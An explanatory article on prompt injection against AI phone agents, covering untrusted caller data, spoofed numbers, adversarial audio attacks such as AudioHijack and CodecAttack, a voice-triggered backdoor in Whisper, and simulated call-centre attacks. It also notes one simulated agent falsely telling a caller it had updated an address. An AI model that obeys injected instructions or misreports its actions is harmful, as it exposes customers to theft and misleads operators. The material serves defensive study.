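# Prompt injection through speech and caller identity data in AI telephone agents

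## How an AI agent handles a customer's call

A voice agent is software that uses a language model to hold telephone conversations and take actions. Businesses use voice agents to answer customer calls, check who is calling and make changes to accounts. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow instructions that the business running the agent did not authorise. This input can arrive in the caller's speech, or in a name, number or customer record that the agent's software fetches while the phone is still ringing.

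Security practitioners consider prompt injection a major risk for applications that use language models. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again ranked it first in the third version of its list of top risks for these applications. It ranked first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

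### One call, from ringing to hang-up

Suppose Helen Marsh orders a desk from a furniture shop, then moves house. She calls the shop to change the delivery address, and a voice agent answers.

Her call starts on the ordinary telephone network. A telephone provider converts it to SIP, a protocol for internet phone calls, and passes it to the company that hosts the model. If that company is OpenAI, its service sends the shop's server a notice of the incoming call, which includes the calling number and the number dialled. The server then accepts or rejects the call. If it accepts, it supplies the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and settings such as the agent's voice. OpenAI tells developers to treat the caller details in the notice as "untrusted caller metadata, not authorization". So the shop can use the number to help route the call, but it must establish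 what the caller is allowed to do some other way.

Many systems look the caller up before anyone has spoken. *Twilio personalization*, a developer guide from the voice software company ElevenLabs, describes a set-up in which the service sends the caller's number to the operator's server while the call is connecting and Helen hears the usual ringing tone. The server can send back the customer's name, account status and date of last contact. Retell AI, which sells a similar platform, can match the number against a contact list and pass the matching contact's fields to the agent. An operator can also switch on a "contact memory", a running summary of past conversations that the platform adds to the model's context (everything the model reads before it produces its next words). The agent says "Hello, Helen" only because the number matched, so if a stranger is using her number, the greeting reveals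 her first name to them.

Twilio's *Getting and sending WebSocket messages* describes the messages exchanged during a conversation between a caller and an agent. Twilio, a company that connects software to the phone network, handles speech recognition (turning speech into text) and speech synthesis, while the shop's own application runs the language model. An opening message gives the application the caller's number, a field for the caller's name and any extra values the operator has configured. After Helen speaks, another message delivers the transcript, with a language tag and a marker for whether she has finished. If she presses a key, a message delivers that one digit. The application sends back text, which Twilio speaks. If Helen talks over the agent, Twilio reports how much of the sentence had played before she interrupted.

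Twilio requires the application to check a cryptographic signature on the messages it receives. The signature shows that a message came from Twilio, but not that the number or name in it is true.

Helen says she has moved and wants the desk sent to her new house. The model requests her order record through a tool call, which is a request to run a function. The shop's software runs the function and returns the record, which is added to the context as more text. The agent asks its identity questions, takes the new address, reads it back and makes a second tool call to save it. *Prompting Voice Agents*, a guide from the speech technology company Deepgram, advises operators to write explicit triggers for tool calls into the prompt, such as looking up an appointment when the caller gives a confirmation code. The guide also warns that models break even emphatic rules, and recommends using the prompt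 to state policy and server code to enforce it. After Helen hangs up, the platform may store a summary of the call, which can be added to the context the next time she calls.

Calls like this often go wrong even without an attacker. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran simulated customer-service calls with three voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026. All the audio went through a telephone codec, which compresses speech for transmission and discards part of the signal. The models completed 31 to 51% of 278 tasks when callers spoke clear American English, and 26 to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions. A strong text model completed 85% of the same tasks. In a sample of failed calls, the main problem was identity checks, where agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. In one simulation,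 the agent told the caller it had updated the shipping address when it had made no tool call.

That last failure can also make an attack look successful, because an agent that an attacker has persuaded may announce a change without making it. A sound test therefore checks the database instead of relying on what the agent said.

### With a transcript and without one

The Twilio arrangement is a cascaded agent, made up of a separate speech recognizer, text language model and speech synthesizer. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of twelve voice systems, points out that the language model in a cascade works from the transcript and never receives the audio.

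This design is attractive for security because the operator can store exactly the words the model read. If an attack succeeds, the log will contain its payload, the part of the input that carries the attacker's instruction or false value. The operator can also put a check between the transcript and the model. OpenAI's *Voice agents* gives the example of running policy checks before the text agent responds and generating speech only once the workflow has reached an approved answer. An earlier edition recommended this design for support lines and for work that needs many approvals.

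The model in a cascaded system works from a transcript, so it reasons from any errors the transcript contains. If speech recognition turns "Marsh" into "March", the agent searches for a customer who does not exist. Bogavelli and colleagues found that, across seven cascaded systems, accuracy on names, codes and similar items correlated strongly with task completion (0.93). A French-accented synthetic voice cut these systems' task completion by ten percentage points on average. The three speech-to-speech systems showed no significant loss of accuracy, though the test used only one voice and one accent.

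A speech-to-speech agent uses a model that takes in audio directly, without needing a transcript. Operators can usually still get a transcript, but it is a by-product. In the reference pages for its Realtime API, OpenAI explains that a separate speech recognition model writes the transcript, which may arrive before or after the agent's response. OpenAI advises developers to treat it as guidance about the audio, not as precisely what the model heard. A developer's forum post, *Gemini Live API*, describes a harmless mismatch in Google's equivalent service. The developer said "My wifi doesn't work" and the transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model correctly answered the question about wifi.

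That mismatch is also a security problem, because a filter that reads the transcript could pass a harmless sentence while the model responds to something else in the audio. The transcript may also come late, so the filter may not finish its check until after the agent has acted. In this design, the tool call is a better place for a check. Bogavelli and colleagues note that speech-to-speech models can produce text to invoke tools, so the operator's software still receives a written request, such as one to change an address, regardless of what was in the audio.

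Some products mix the two designs. Some feed audio straight to a model and synthesise speech from its written reply, so they handle input as speech-to-speech agents do. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, one model handles the spoken conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. That backend can be the operator's existing text agent. The operator can log and check what reaches it, but by then the live model has interpreted the caller's speech.

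### Why a model mixes up data and instructions

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Explanations of it usually begin with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed value separately, so the database engine never treats the value as a command.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and this process does not inherently distinguish between text from the operator, the caller or a database. Developers can label the data, or train models to give the operator's text priority, but these methods add a distinction that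 is not built into the technology. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line in the CV directing the model to approve it.

Phone platforms make it easy to mix the two kinds of text. On Retell AI, an operator writes a placeholder in the prompt and the platform replaces it with the value. The support thread *Agent unable to reliably access static call variables like from_number*, opened by william.szachnitowsk, recommends a prompt line that states the caller's phone number in an ordinary sentence, with a placeholder for the number. The line reads as intended when the value is a number, but if the placeholder stands for a free-text field and someone has stored a sentence there, that sentence appears in the middle of the operator's instructions. ElevenLabs also lets operators put stored values into system prompts, greetings and tool parameters.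 In the sample server response in its Twilio guide, the field that sets the agent's prompt contains only a customer's bank balance and home city.

Writers on the subject distinguish direct from indirect injection, a division that IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* takes from the US standards institute NIST. In direct injection, the attacker speaks or writes to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker's text or audio reaches the model inside data it processes, such as a CV or a customer record. A phone agent faces both, and one person can try both by opening an online account with an instruction in the name field and then calling the agent.

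What the caller says can also cross this boundary within a single call. Retell AI offers a tool that saves details from the conversation as variables, which later prompts and tool calls can use.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. The practical advice is to assume that an attacker who can steer the model can do whatever its tools can do. If the furniture shop's address tool accepts any order number, the attacker could use it on any order in the system, not only Helen's. David C argues from how models work, not from measurements, that the problem may never be fully curable. Experiments on training and labelling give evidence on how far that claim holds in practice.

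### What reaches the model, and who put it there

Seven kinds of item can enter the context during Helen's call. The last column of the table gives the most that a careful operator would let each kind determine.

| Item | Who can set it | What the agent should let it decide |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | The caller, or anyone else audible on the line | Which task to begin, but not whether the caller is entitled to it |
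| Spoken name | The caller; speech recognition may then alter it | Which record to search for |
| Keypad digits | The caller, or a device playing the tones | Which order to look up; whether a code matches, if ordinary software does the comparing |
| Caller number | The phone system at the calling end, which can forge it | Which record to try first |
| Caller name | The calling phone system, or a phone company's name database | Nothing that matters to the account |
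| Stored customer record | Staff and company software, but also customers, through web forms and earlier calls | Facts about the order, once the caller has passed the identity check |
| Notes from earlier calls | Staff or a model, summarising what earlier callers said | What to ask about, but not whether this caller has proved who they are |

Keypad digits are the safest item on the list against prompt injection because they can't hold a sentence. Each of OpenAI's keypad events carries only one of sixteen symbols. A caller can still enter false or stolen digits.

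The stored record deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because customers write some of the text in the company's database. Helen typed her own name when she registered, and she may have typed a delivery note too. Notes from earlier calls are worse, since they can make a caller's unproven claim look like an internal finding.

### Four problems that look alike

A thief who wants Helen's desk delivered to a different house could try four quite different methods, and people tend to call all of them prompt injection.

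The thief might put an instruction in a field of the record. For example, a delivery note that would normally mention a side gate could contain an instruction to skip the identity check. If the agent complies when it reads the record, this is indirect prompt injection in the strict sense. The attack works only because a language model reads the field. A conventional order system would just print the note on a label.

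An attacker can deceive the agent with false data that contains no instruction. Callers can forge the number they display, so the thief's call shows Helen's number although it comes from another phone. If the shop has instructed the agent to treat a matching number as proof of identity, the agent follows that rule and sends the desk to the thief. Training the model to disregard stray instructions would not help, because the attack doesn't use any.

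In impersonation, every value on file may be correct. A thief reads Helen's name, postcode and order number off discarded paperwork, then calls and claims to be her. The thief lies only about who is speaking, and could deceive a human clerk just as easily. Using a cloned voice is also impersonation, because a person listening in would hear the same words as the model.

Altered audio, or adversarial audio, is sound changed so that a model interprets it or acts on it in a way a human listener would not expect. It delivers a payload, which may be an instruction or a false value. It is particularly dangerous because staff who play back the recording may notice nothing wrong.

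Real attacks can combine these, for example when a well-informed impersonator uses a forged number. The distinction still matters when reading the research, because studies usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the study defines it. If the goal was to get an agent to accept a forged number, a high rate is evidence of weak identity checks but shows very little about whether the model can tell data from instructions.

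### The caller is a customer and may be an attacker

An assistant that summarises email can protect its user with a fairly simple rule. It takes instructions from the user and treats the contents of the emails as data. This rule underlies the definition of prompt injection in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which describes instructions placed in external content to make a model do something "the user did not ask for".

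The user of a shop's phone line is whoever calls. The agent must protect the shop and the customer whose account is at stake, who may not be the caller. When Helen asks to change her address, she is giving an instruction to an agent that cannot see her. Carrying out such instructions is the agent's job, so it could not do that job if it were told to ignore instructions from callers.

The agent also can't reliably tell from the wording of a request whether the caller is honest. Helen, calling from a removal van, might ask it to skip the security questions because she is in a hurry, and the thief might do the same. A filter would have very little information to tell them apart. OpenAI makes much the same point about filters in general, saying that detecting a well-developed manipulation amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Here the shop doesn't need to know which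 caller it has, because the agent should refuse the request from either one.

OpenAI compares AI agents to human customer-service staff, who act for their employer while dealing all day with people who may mislead them. A clerk who can issue refunds works under rules, but the employer expects that some callers will still fool the clerk, so its systems cap what any one customer can receive. The comparison is a good guide to design, but OpenAI offers it as an analogy and reports no results from phone agents.

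For the furniture shop, it suggests that a caller's words should only select from the actions open to someone in that caller's position. Anyone may ask about opening hours. A caller who has passed the identity check may redirect their own order, but nothing they say should let them redirect someone else's. David C quotes the same idea from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is easy to apply to an email from a stranger, who has no privileges. A phone agent has to work out during the call which party it is dealing with. Much of its evidence comes from the caller, and phone agents have misheard names even when callers spelled them out.

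## Experiments with altered audio, in the laboratory and over phone lines

An attacker who calls the furniture shop can play an altered recording into the call instead of speaking. Researchers have studied such adversarial audio for about a decade. They fed sound files directly to a model in most experiments and sent the sound through a telephone network in only a few.

### From hidden commands to hijacked models

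*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) traces early attacks on voice assistants and speech recognizers to 2015 and 2016, when researchers played garbled commands aloud to phone assistants such as Google Now and Siri. A 2017 attack used ultrasound, which people cannot hear. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech recognizer, transcribed them as phrases the researchers had chosen. The same year Lea Schönherr and colleagues introduced psychoacoustic hiding, which places the changes where louder sounds in the recording keep people from hearing them.

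Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) left psychoacoustic hiding out of their comparisons in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes the hidden changes.

In those years a successful attack produced a wrong transcript, and the damage depended on what a fairly simple assistant did with it. Against a speech-to-speech agent, altered audio can target the agent's behaviour directly. The attack has become harder in one respect, because a speech recognizer works from the audio alone, while a language model's output also depends on a system prompt, earlier turns and the user's request, and the attacker may be unable to see any of these.

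### How a small change alters the output

A speech model receives sound as a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second, and computes from them how likely each possible next piece of text is. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate, for every number, whether raising or lowering it makes a particular output more likely. Changing one number slightly has almost no effect, but thousands of tiny changes that all favor the same output can transform what the model produces, while a listener notices at most a faint noise.

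Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, measured how much the direction of the changes matters. They took 1,000 recordings of people reading aloud and changed each number by at most a thousandth of the recording's peak level. Random changes left the word error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognizer, at about 5%, the same as on clean audio, while calculated changes raised it to 38%. With a limit 20 times as large, the error rate was 6% for random changes and 96% for calculated ones, although the two sets of recordings scored about equally badly on a standard measure of sound quality.

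An attacker who alters a recording may want to cause an error of any kind or to produce a chosen output. Let x be the recording, δ the change, f the model and y the correct transcript, and suppose that no number in δ may exceed some limit ε. The loss L(f(x + δ), y) measures how badly the model's output fits y. To cause any error, the attacker looks for the δ that makes this loss as large as possible. To produce a chosen output y\*, the attacker instead makes L(f(x + δ), y\*) as small as possible. Causing any error is much easier, because almost any wrong transcript will do.

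On a customer call, a forced transcription error might stop the agent from finding an account, or keep a telltale phrase out of a transcript that a filter checks. But to deliver an instruction, such as one to change Helen's delivery address, the attacker needs specific words to appear in the transcript.

### AudioHijack

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published an attack they call AudioHijack. In their scenario, a person gives an assistant a sound file, such as a meeting recording, with a spoken or typed request. A third party has already tampered with the file. This attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters but cannot see or change the request, so the altered file has to work whatever the user asks.

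The altered audio leads the model to produce words the attacker chose, and the model then tends to continue as though the user had asked for them. Chen and colleagues shape the changes to resemble a room's natural echo. They found only one earlier study of this kind of third-party attack, a 2023 proof of concept that used plainly audible changes on two models.

They tested 13 open models that take in audio directly, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and six kinds of misbehaviour:

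- claiming that the audio is empty or that the model cannot process it
- refusing harmless requests
- stating falsehoods
- passing on a phishing link
- adopting a different persona
- misusing tools

For the first five kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues prepared 15-second clips using 100 user requests and tested them on 100 others, for a total of 13,000 trials. On average, the models behaved as the attacker intended in 84 to 94% of trials, depending on the misbehaviour, as judged by three other language models. SpeechGPT resisted much better, misbehaving in 15 to 42% of trials. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of audio tokens, which leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustments.

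Only three of the models could use tools. The researchers gave them functions for searching the web, downloading a file, listing the calendar and sending email, and counted an attack as successful only when the tool call ran with the right name and arguments. Averaged over the three models, the success rate ranged from 79% for listing the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker to 96% for a web search. The paper gives this range as its headline result.

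Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, completed the calendar-and-email task in only 59% of trials. It often failed because it asked the user to confirm before sending the email. This is a useful safeguard when an honest user is present, but on a customer line the agent would be asking the attacker to confirm.

Chen and colleagues then sent altered clips to three commercially hosted models, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small. The clips triggered tool misuse in 58% of attempts on Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Voxtral-Mini and 41% on Voxtral-Small. For each misbehaviour the researchers used 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local model, so these rates measure how often a working attack transfers to a hosted model, not how often a new one succeeds. For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, the local model was an open version of the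 hosted one. Voxtral-Small shares its audio encoder with the local model but has a different language model, and every kind of misbehaviour succeeded less often on it than on the hosted Voxtral-Mini. The phishing link appeared in only 14% of attempts on Voxtral-Small. The researchers reported the weaknesses to both companies. They had defined the tools themselves, so the tests involved no business's phone line or customer accounts.

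The paper bases its claim that the altered audio is imperceptible on computed measures, and no human listeners took part in the study. Speech clips scored 3.16 on PESQ, a measure that predicts how people would rate speech quality. An unchanged recording scores about 4.6. The comparison recording already had echo added, so the score doesn't reflect any loss of quality from the echo, but a slight echo would probably arouse little suspicion on a phone line.

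Simple defences did little. Adding a warning with examples to the prompt lowered the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most misbehaviours. When the researchers asked the model to check its own replies, it caught 28% of attacks. A detector that examined the model's internal attention weights caught 93%, but only 69% once the attacker adjusted the audio to avoid it. Businesses that rent a hosted model usually can't see those weights.

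### How far AudioHijack fits a customer call

AudioHijack works on models that take in audio directly. To attack a cascaded agent, the attacker would have to make the speech recognizer transcribe the audio as the instruction, much as Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe audio as phrases they chose. The instruction would then appear in the log.

AudioHijack depends on an innocent user who submits a tampered file, whereas on a customer line the attacker is usually the caller. This makes the attack easier in some ways, because the caller controls all the audio and its timing, and there is no victim in the conversation who might notice something odd. But a caller can also say the instruction aloud, so altered audio is worth the trouble only if it achieves something that spoken persuasion does not, such as getting past a filter that checks the transcript.

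The third-party version could still arise if a customer plays a voicemail message to the agent or calls with someone else's audio in the background. The closest situation Chen and colleagues discuss, though they did not test it, is an online meeting in which one participant sends altered sound to an assistant that is listening to everyone.

A caller can't easily find out which model answers the shop's phone, and an attack made for the wrong model may fail. Roh and colleagues attacked three audio models and found that clips made for one did not work on the other two. Chen and colleagues also describe the transfer of attacks between model families as insufficient.

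The attacker would also have to prepare the sound in advance. Making one clip for the smallest model, as part of a one-minute recording, took 32 minutes on two professional graphics processors. When only 15 seconds of the recording were altered, the success rate on that model fell from 97% for one-minute recordings to 58% for ten-minute recordings. A customer call also accumulates audio, though as a conversation instead of a single file.

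All the clips in these tests reached the models as digital files. A phone line would have changed them on the way.

### What a phone line does to sound

A traditional phone call carries sound between about 300 and 3,400 Hz. Speech stays intelligible, but the line removes higher frequencies, where an attacker who altered full-quality audio may have put some of the changes. Many mobile and internet calls carry a wider band unless they cross an older network.

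A codec then compresses what remains. G.711, the usual codec on landline networks, records each sample coarsely, with finer steps for quiet sounds. Newer codecs such as Opus analyse the signal and use most of their data for the parts that matter to human hearing. A call may pass through several codecs as it moves between networks.

Digital calls travel in packets, each typically holding about 20 milliseconds of sound. Some packets never arrive (packet loss), and others arrive at uneven intervals (jitter). The receiving equipment holds packets briefly to even out the timing, drops any that come too late and fills the gaps with estimated sound. A listener may notice no more than a click, but each gap removes some of the changes an attacker made to the recording, and the gaps fall in different places on every call.

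### Attacks sent over real phone networks

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack meant for a dissident who wants to stop a government's software from transcribing tapped calls. The method requires no knowledge of the speech recognizer. It splits speech into components and removes the faintest, which people hardly miss but recognizers rely on. The attacker can cause errors but can't choose which words the recognizer produces. In the example that gave the paper its title, a recognizer transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida.

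Abdullah and colleagues fed altered words directly to five speech recognizers. Each recognizer eventually failed on at least 85% of the words, while people could still understand the audio. Google's model for phone calls resisted the alterations better than its ordinary model. The researchers suggest that training on noisy calls gave it some protection, which is mildly encouraging for phone agents.

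For the phone test, the researchers sent altered samples that had already caused errors through Twilio, the internet and AT&T's LTE mobile network to an iPhone 6. They recorded what arrived and gave it to the recognizers. Altered samples still caused errors despite codecs, jitter and packet loss, but the share that did varied with the recognizer and with how the researchers had split up the sound. Removing faint frequencies worked better overall than a second technique that made finer-grained changes, which the researchers believe the network's compression had blurred.

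This evidence comes from a real phone network, but it concerns the easier of the two aims, which is to cause recognition errors. Phone lines distort speech enough to make recognizers transcribe it wrongly even when nobody is attacking, so the distortion can help an attacker who only wants errors, but it would hinder one who needs an exact sentence transcribed.

The researchers also played recordings over the phone to 61 people, who transcribed altered passages with 90% accuracy on average and unaltered ones with 98%. The p-value was 0.024, which missed the strict 1% threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they concluded that the alterations did not significantly affect comprehension. The result would count as significant at the more common 5% level, so the alterations may well have made the speech slightly harder to follow.

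*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) describes attacks meant to get a caller accepted as someone else. Some banks and call centres compare a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint and use a second program, a spoofing countermeasure, to reject machine-made speech. The researchers cloned the victim's voice, then altered the cloned speech so that the countermeasure would accept it as human and it would still match the voiceprint. The attacker has about 15 minutes of the victim's speech and no access to the target system's internals. In a phone attack, the attacker can feed the audio into the call directly from a computer, which avoids distortion from a loudspeaker or microphone.

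Kassis and Hengartner describe their attack as the first targeted one over a telephone network against such combined systems. Their highest success rate without inside knowledge was 93.57%, which they report as their best result overall, not as a result for phone calls. They tested research systems with countermeasures from leading entries in a 2019 competition, so the figure doesn't apply to any particular bank.

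A countermeasure gives one of two answers, and the attacker only has to change that answer. Making a language model produce a full sentence requires much finer control, so success against voice checks over the phone doesn't show that a hidden instruction would also get through. Attacks on voice checks use altered audio to impersonate someone. If the furniture shop relied on a voiceprint, the thief could pass the identity check and then ask for the address change in ordinary words.

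### Compression as protection and as a way in

For some years, research suggested that compression helps defend against altered audio, which would give every phone call some protection. According to Roh and colleagues, a 2020 study found that MP3 compression removed changes aimed at DeepSpeech, and a detection system called WaveGuard used the same fragility. In a 2025 study of attacks on audio language models, the attack failed almost completely after the audio passed through a neural codec, which has learned from examples how to compress sound. The researchers called such codecs "the most effective defense".

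Prescott and colleagues tested neural codecs as a defence in more detail, passing attacked recordings through three of them before speech recognition. When the attacker did not know about the codec, Whisper's word error rate fell from 38% to between 9 and 11%. MP3 and Opus at very low data rates lowered it only to about 19 to 20%. With a second recognizer, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus raised the error rate from 10% to about 17%, presumably because such heavy compression did more harm to the speech than to the attack.

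The researchers then assumed that the attacker knew about the codec and could allow for it. A standard method for simulating such an attacker made little progress, because the codec's rounding steps spoiled its calculations. Whisper's error rate was only about 7%, even with a larger limit on the changes, which made the neural codecs look stronger still. When Prescott and colleagues used a method suited to the rounding steps, error rates rose substantially at most codec settings. A low success rate in a test of a defence can therefore mean that the test attack was weak. Their attacks only forced errors, and the tests did not include a phone channel.

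In CodecAttack, published in May 2026, Roh and colleagues tried to force chosen words through a codec. They changed the compact description of the sound that a neural codec produces, rather than changing the sound wave directly. Codecs are designed to preserve certain features of a sound, so changes to those features are more likely to survive compression. The researchers had full knowledge of each target model, and while preparing the audio, they ran it through Opus at several data rates.

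One of their three scenarios was a bank's voice agent. They altered 50 recordings of routine banking requests to make the model output a target sentence, such as one confirming a transfer or disclosing a PIN. The table gives the percentage of recordings for which the model's output contained the exact target sentence after Opus compression, at the researchers' main setting.

| Model | 16 kbps | 24 kbps | 32 kbps | 64 kbps | 128 kbps |
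|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 44 | 50 | 80 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36 | 56 | 62 | 76 | 82 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 40 | 48 |

The paper's headline average success rate of 85.5% at moderate data rates covers job interviews and music classification as well as banking, and the music tasks were easier. Internet voice calls often use Opus towards the lower end of this range, where the banking attack succeeded between 2 and 62% of the time. The codec also mattered. After compression with AAC-LC, which the researchers had not used to prepare the audio, the banking attack succeeded 54 to 66% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni and at most 2% of the time on the other two models.

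For comparison, Roh and colleagues also tested an attack that alters the sound wave directly, with the same preparation against Opus. On Qwen2-Audio in the banking scenario, its success rate did not exceed 26% at any data rate. Without this preparation, CodecAttack's success rate in one of the music tasks fell to zero at 32 kbps and below.

So the older results hold for attackers who ignore compression, but the newer ones show that attackers who plan for it can often succeed. A phone agent's operator should assume that attackers will plan for it, because it is well known that phone calls are compressed. Compression still makes attacks harder, and in CodecAttack it led to audible distortion. The banking recordings remained intelligible but scored only about 1.7 on PESQ, and Roh and colleagues acknowledge that a change has to be audible to people to survive a codec. Poor sound wouldn't necessarily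 stop an automated agent from responding, but it might make someone reviewing the recording suspicious.

It is unclear whether CodecAttack would work over an ordinary phone line. Roh and colleagues name G.711 among the codecs an attacker could face, but they tested only Opus, MP3 and AAC-LC, in software, without a live call, packet loss or jitter. About 88% of the energy in their changes to the audio lay below 4,000 Hz, and a phone line would carry much of that. But between 33 and 42%, depending on the analysis, lay below 400 Hz. A traditional line removes frequencies below about 300 Hz, so it would remove some of the changes that helped the attack survive Opus.

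### A speech recognizer with a hidden trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who tampers with the speech model itself, rather than sending it altered sound like the attackers above. The attacker, perhaps an insider or a dishonest supplier, does this while someone is fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular use). The tampering creates a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears. Here the trigger is one person's natural voice, and the model transcribes everyone else more or less normally.

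The researchers trained Whisper to replace whatever the actor Judi Dench said with a fixed phrase, using two minutes of her real speech plus cloned speech. The model did so for 90% of new recordings of her and for fewer than 2% of recordings of other people. With four other well-known actors, the success rate was between 50 and 68%.

In a second experiment, the compromised model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the end of her transcript. The researchers passed the transcripts to agents in a simulated bank, using GPT-4o and three Claude models from Anthropic. The compromised Whisper inserted the request in 93% of her recordings. When the request was present, the agents made the transfer in 48 to 82% of the cases tried, depending on the model. Multiplying the two rates suggests that between 45 and 77% of her recordings would have led to a transfer. When the transcripts came from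 a compromised version of Qwen2.5-Omni, GPT-4o made the transfer in 95% of the cases where the request was present. These figures come from the body of the paper; the abstract gives 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for the transfer.

The agents had little basis for flagging the request, because it arrived as part of the user's own message. In a cascaded agent's log, the transcript would include the payload but attribute it to the customer. If Helen disputed the transfer, the transcript would count against her, and only the call recording would show that she had never asked for it.

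Krčo and colleagues also filtered the recordings to the telephone band of 300 to 3,400 Hz. In the fixed-phrase experiment, the backdoor's average success rate over three training runs fell from 90% to 53%. The standard deviation was 49 percentage points, so the backdoor must have almost never worked in one run and worked almost every time in another. Three runs are too few to say which result is typical. The researchers applied only the filter and did not pass the audio through a codec or phone network.

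The most practical remedy they found was further fine-tuning on clean speech. It cut the Whisper backdoor to 2.3% or less for both actors they tested, even when the clean data included no recordings of the target. It worked less well on Qwen2.5-Omni, where one round of clean training lowered the average only from 46% to 33%. The risk is greatest for a business that takes a speech model from a source it can't verify and uses it unchanged. Ordinary callers can't mount this attack, and instructing the language model on how to treat callers would not help it detect false transcripts.

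### What a live call adds

None of these experiments combined a chosen instruction, a real phone connection and a completed tool call. AudioHijack produced tool calls from clean audio files. The Kenansville samples crossed a mobile network but could not carry an instruction. In CodecAttack, success meant only that the target text appeared in the model's output.

The results can't simply be multiplied together to fill the gap. Reducing AudioHijack's 65% success rate for tool misuse on Voxtral-Mini by the losses seen in CodecAttack would be unreliable, because the two attacks change the sound in different ways, and a codec that preserves one may destroy the other. The chance of success over repeated calls is also hard to estimate. If each call had an independent 10% chance of success, ten calls would give the attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success. But a recording may fail for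 a reason that applies to every call, in which case calling again gains nothing.

A live agent also processes sound in ways these tests left out. Its software decides when the caller has finished speaking, and may suppress noise or cut off the audio when the agent starts to talk. Any of these steps could split a 15-second clip or change its timing. The agent also speaks between the caller's turns, and each exchange adds to the context the attacker must overcome. These effects might make attacks much harder, but none of these studies measured them.

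Even if the altered audio made the model request a change to Helen's address, the shop's server could still refuse it. The backdoor experiment used a simulated bank that recorded whether the agent made the transfer, and Chen and colleagues counted a tool call as successful once it ran. Neither study tested whether a separate identity check would have stopped the request.

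## Simulated call centres attacked by speech

Anyone can phone a voice agent and try to talk it into doing something it shouldn't, while few people could prepare adversarial audio. Researchers study this simpler attack in simulated call centres, where a language model plays the caller and the agent has access to invented accounts. Another language model usually judges whether the attack worked.

### The Aegis experiments

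*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates a bank's call centre, a company's IT support desk and a logistics firm's dispatch office. In each one, the agent checks the caller's identity before offering services. The bank agent asks for a phone number and a security answer, such as a city of birth. It can then read out balances, transfer money, freeze an account or request a higher credit limit.

The attackers had five goals:

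- authentication bypass: getting protected information or services without passing the identity check
- privacy leakage: getting the agent to reveal personal or internal data
- privilege escalation: getting more than the caller's position allows, such as an excessive credit limit
- data poisoning: getting the agent to accept false information that affects what it does later
- resource abuse: getting the agent to spend time on unrelated requests, such as jokes or homework

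Authentication bypass is mostly impersonation. Data poisoning comes closest to prompt injection because it includes harmful instructions that the caller passes off as company policy.

Li and colleagues tested seven models that take audio input, all released in 2024 or 2025. GPT-4o played the attacker, and its lines reached the agent as synthetic speech. It used five personas: an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a confused elderly person and someone pretending to work for the company. It made ten attempts per persona for each goal, or 50 per goal and 250 per model. In each attempt, it adapted to the agent's replies for up to ten turns. GPT-4o also judged the transcripts and was one of the seven models tested.

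The researchers compared direct database access, which let the agent read the raw customer records, with query-only access, which let it send queries and see the results but not the records. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded under each, starting with direct access.

| Model | Authentication bypass | Privacy leakage | Privilege escalation | Data poisoning | Resource abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
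| GPT-4o | 10.4 → 0 | 16.8 → 0 | 9.5 → 4.4 | 4.8 → 8.4 | 62.6 → 58.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6 → 0 | 18.4 → 0 | 10.6 → 8.4 | 8.4 → 10.8 | 67.4 → 61.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2 → 0 | 21.2 → 0 | 14.4 → 10.2 | 11.2 → 12.4 | 57.8 → 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 → 0 | 13.6 → 0 | 8.4 → 6.0 | 6.2 → 9.2 | 43.4 → 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 → 0 | 15.2 → 0 | 6.4 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 7.2 | 36.8 → 48.0 |
| Qwen2 Audio | 18.0 → 0 | 27.8 → 0 | 27.8 → 14.8 | 18.8 → 15.2 | 71.8 → 71.2 |
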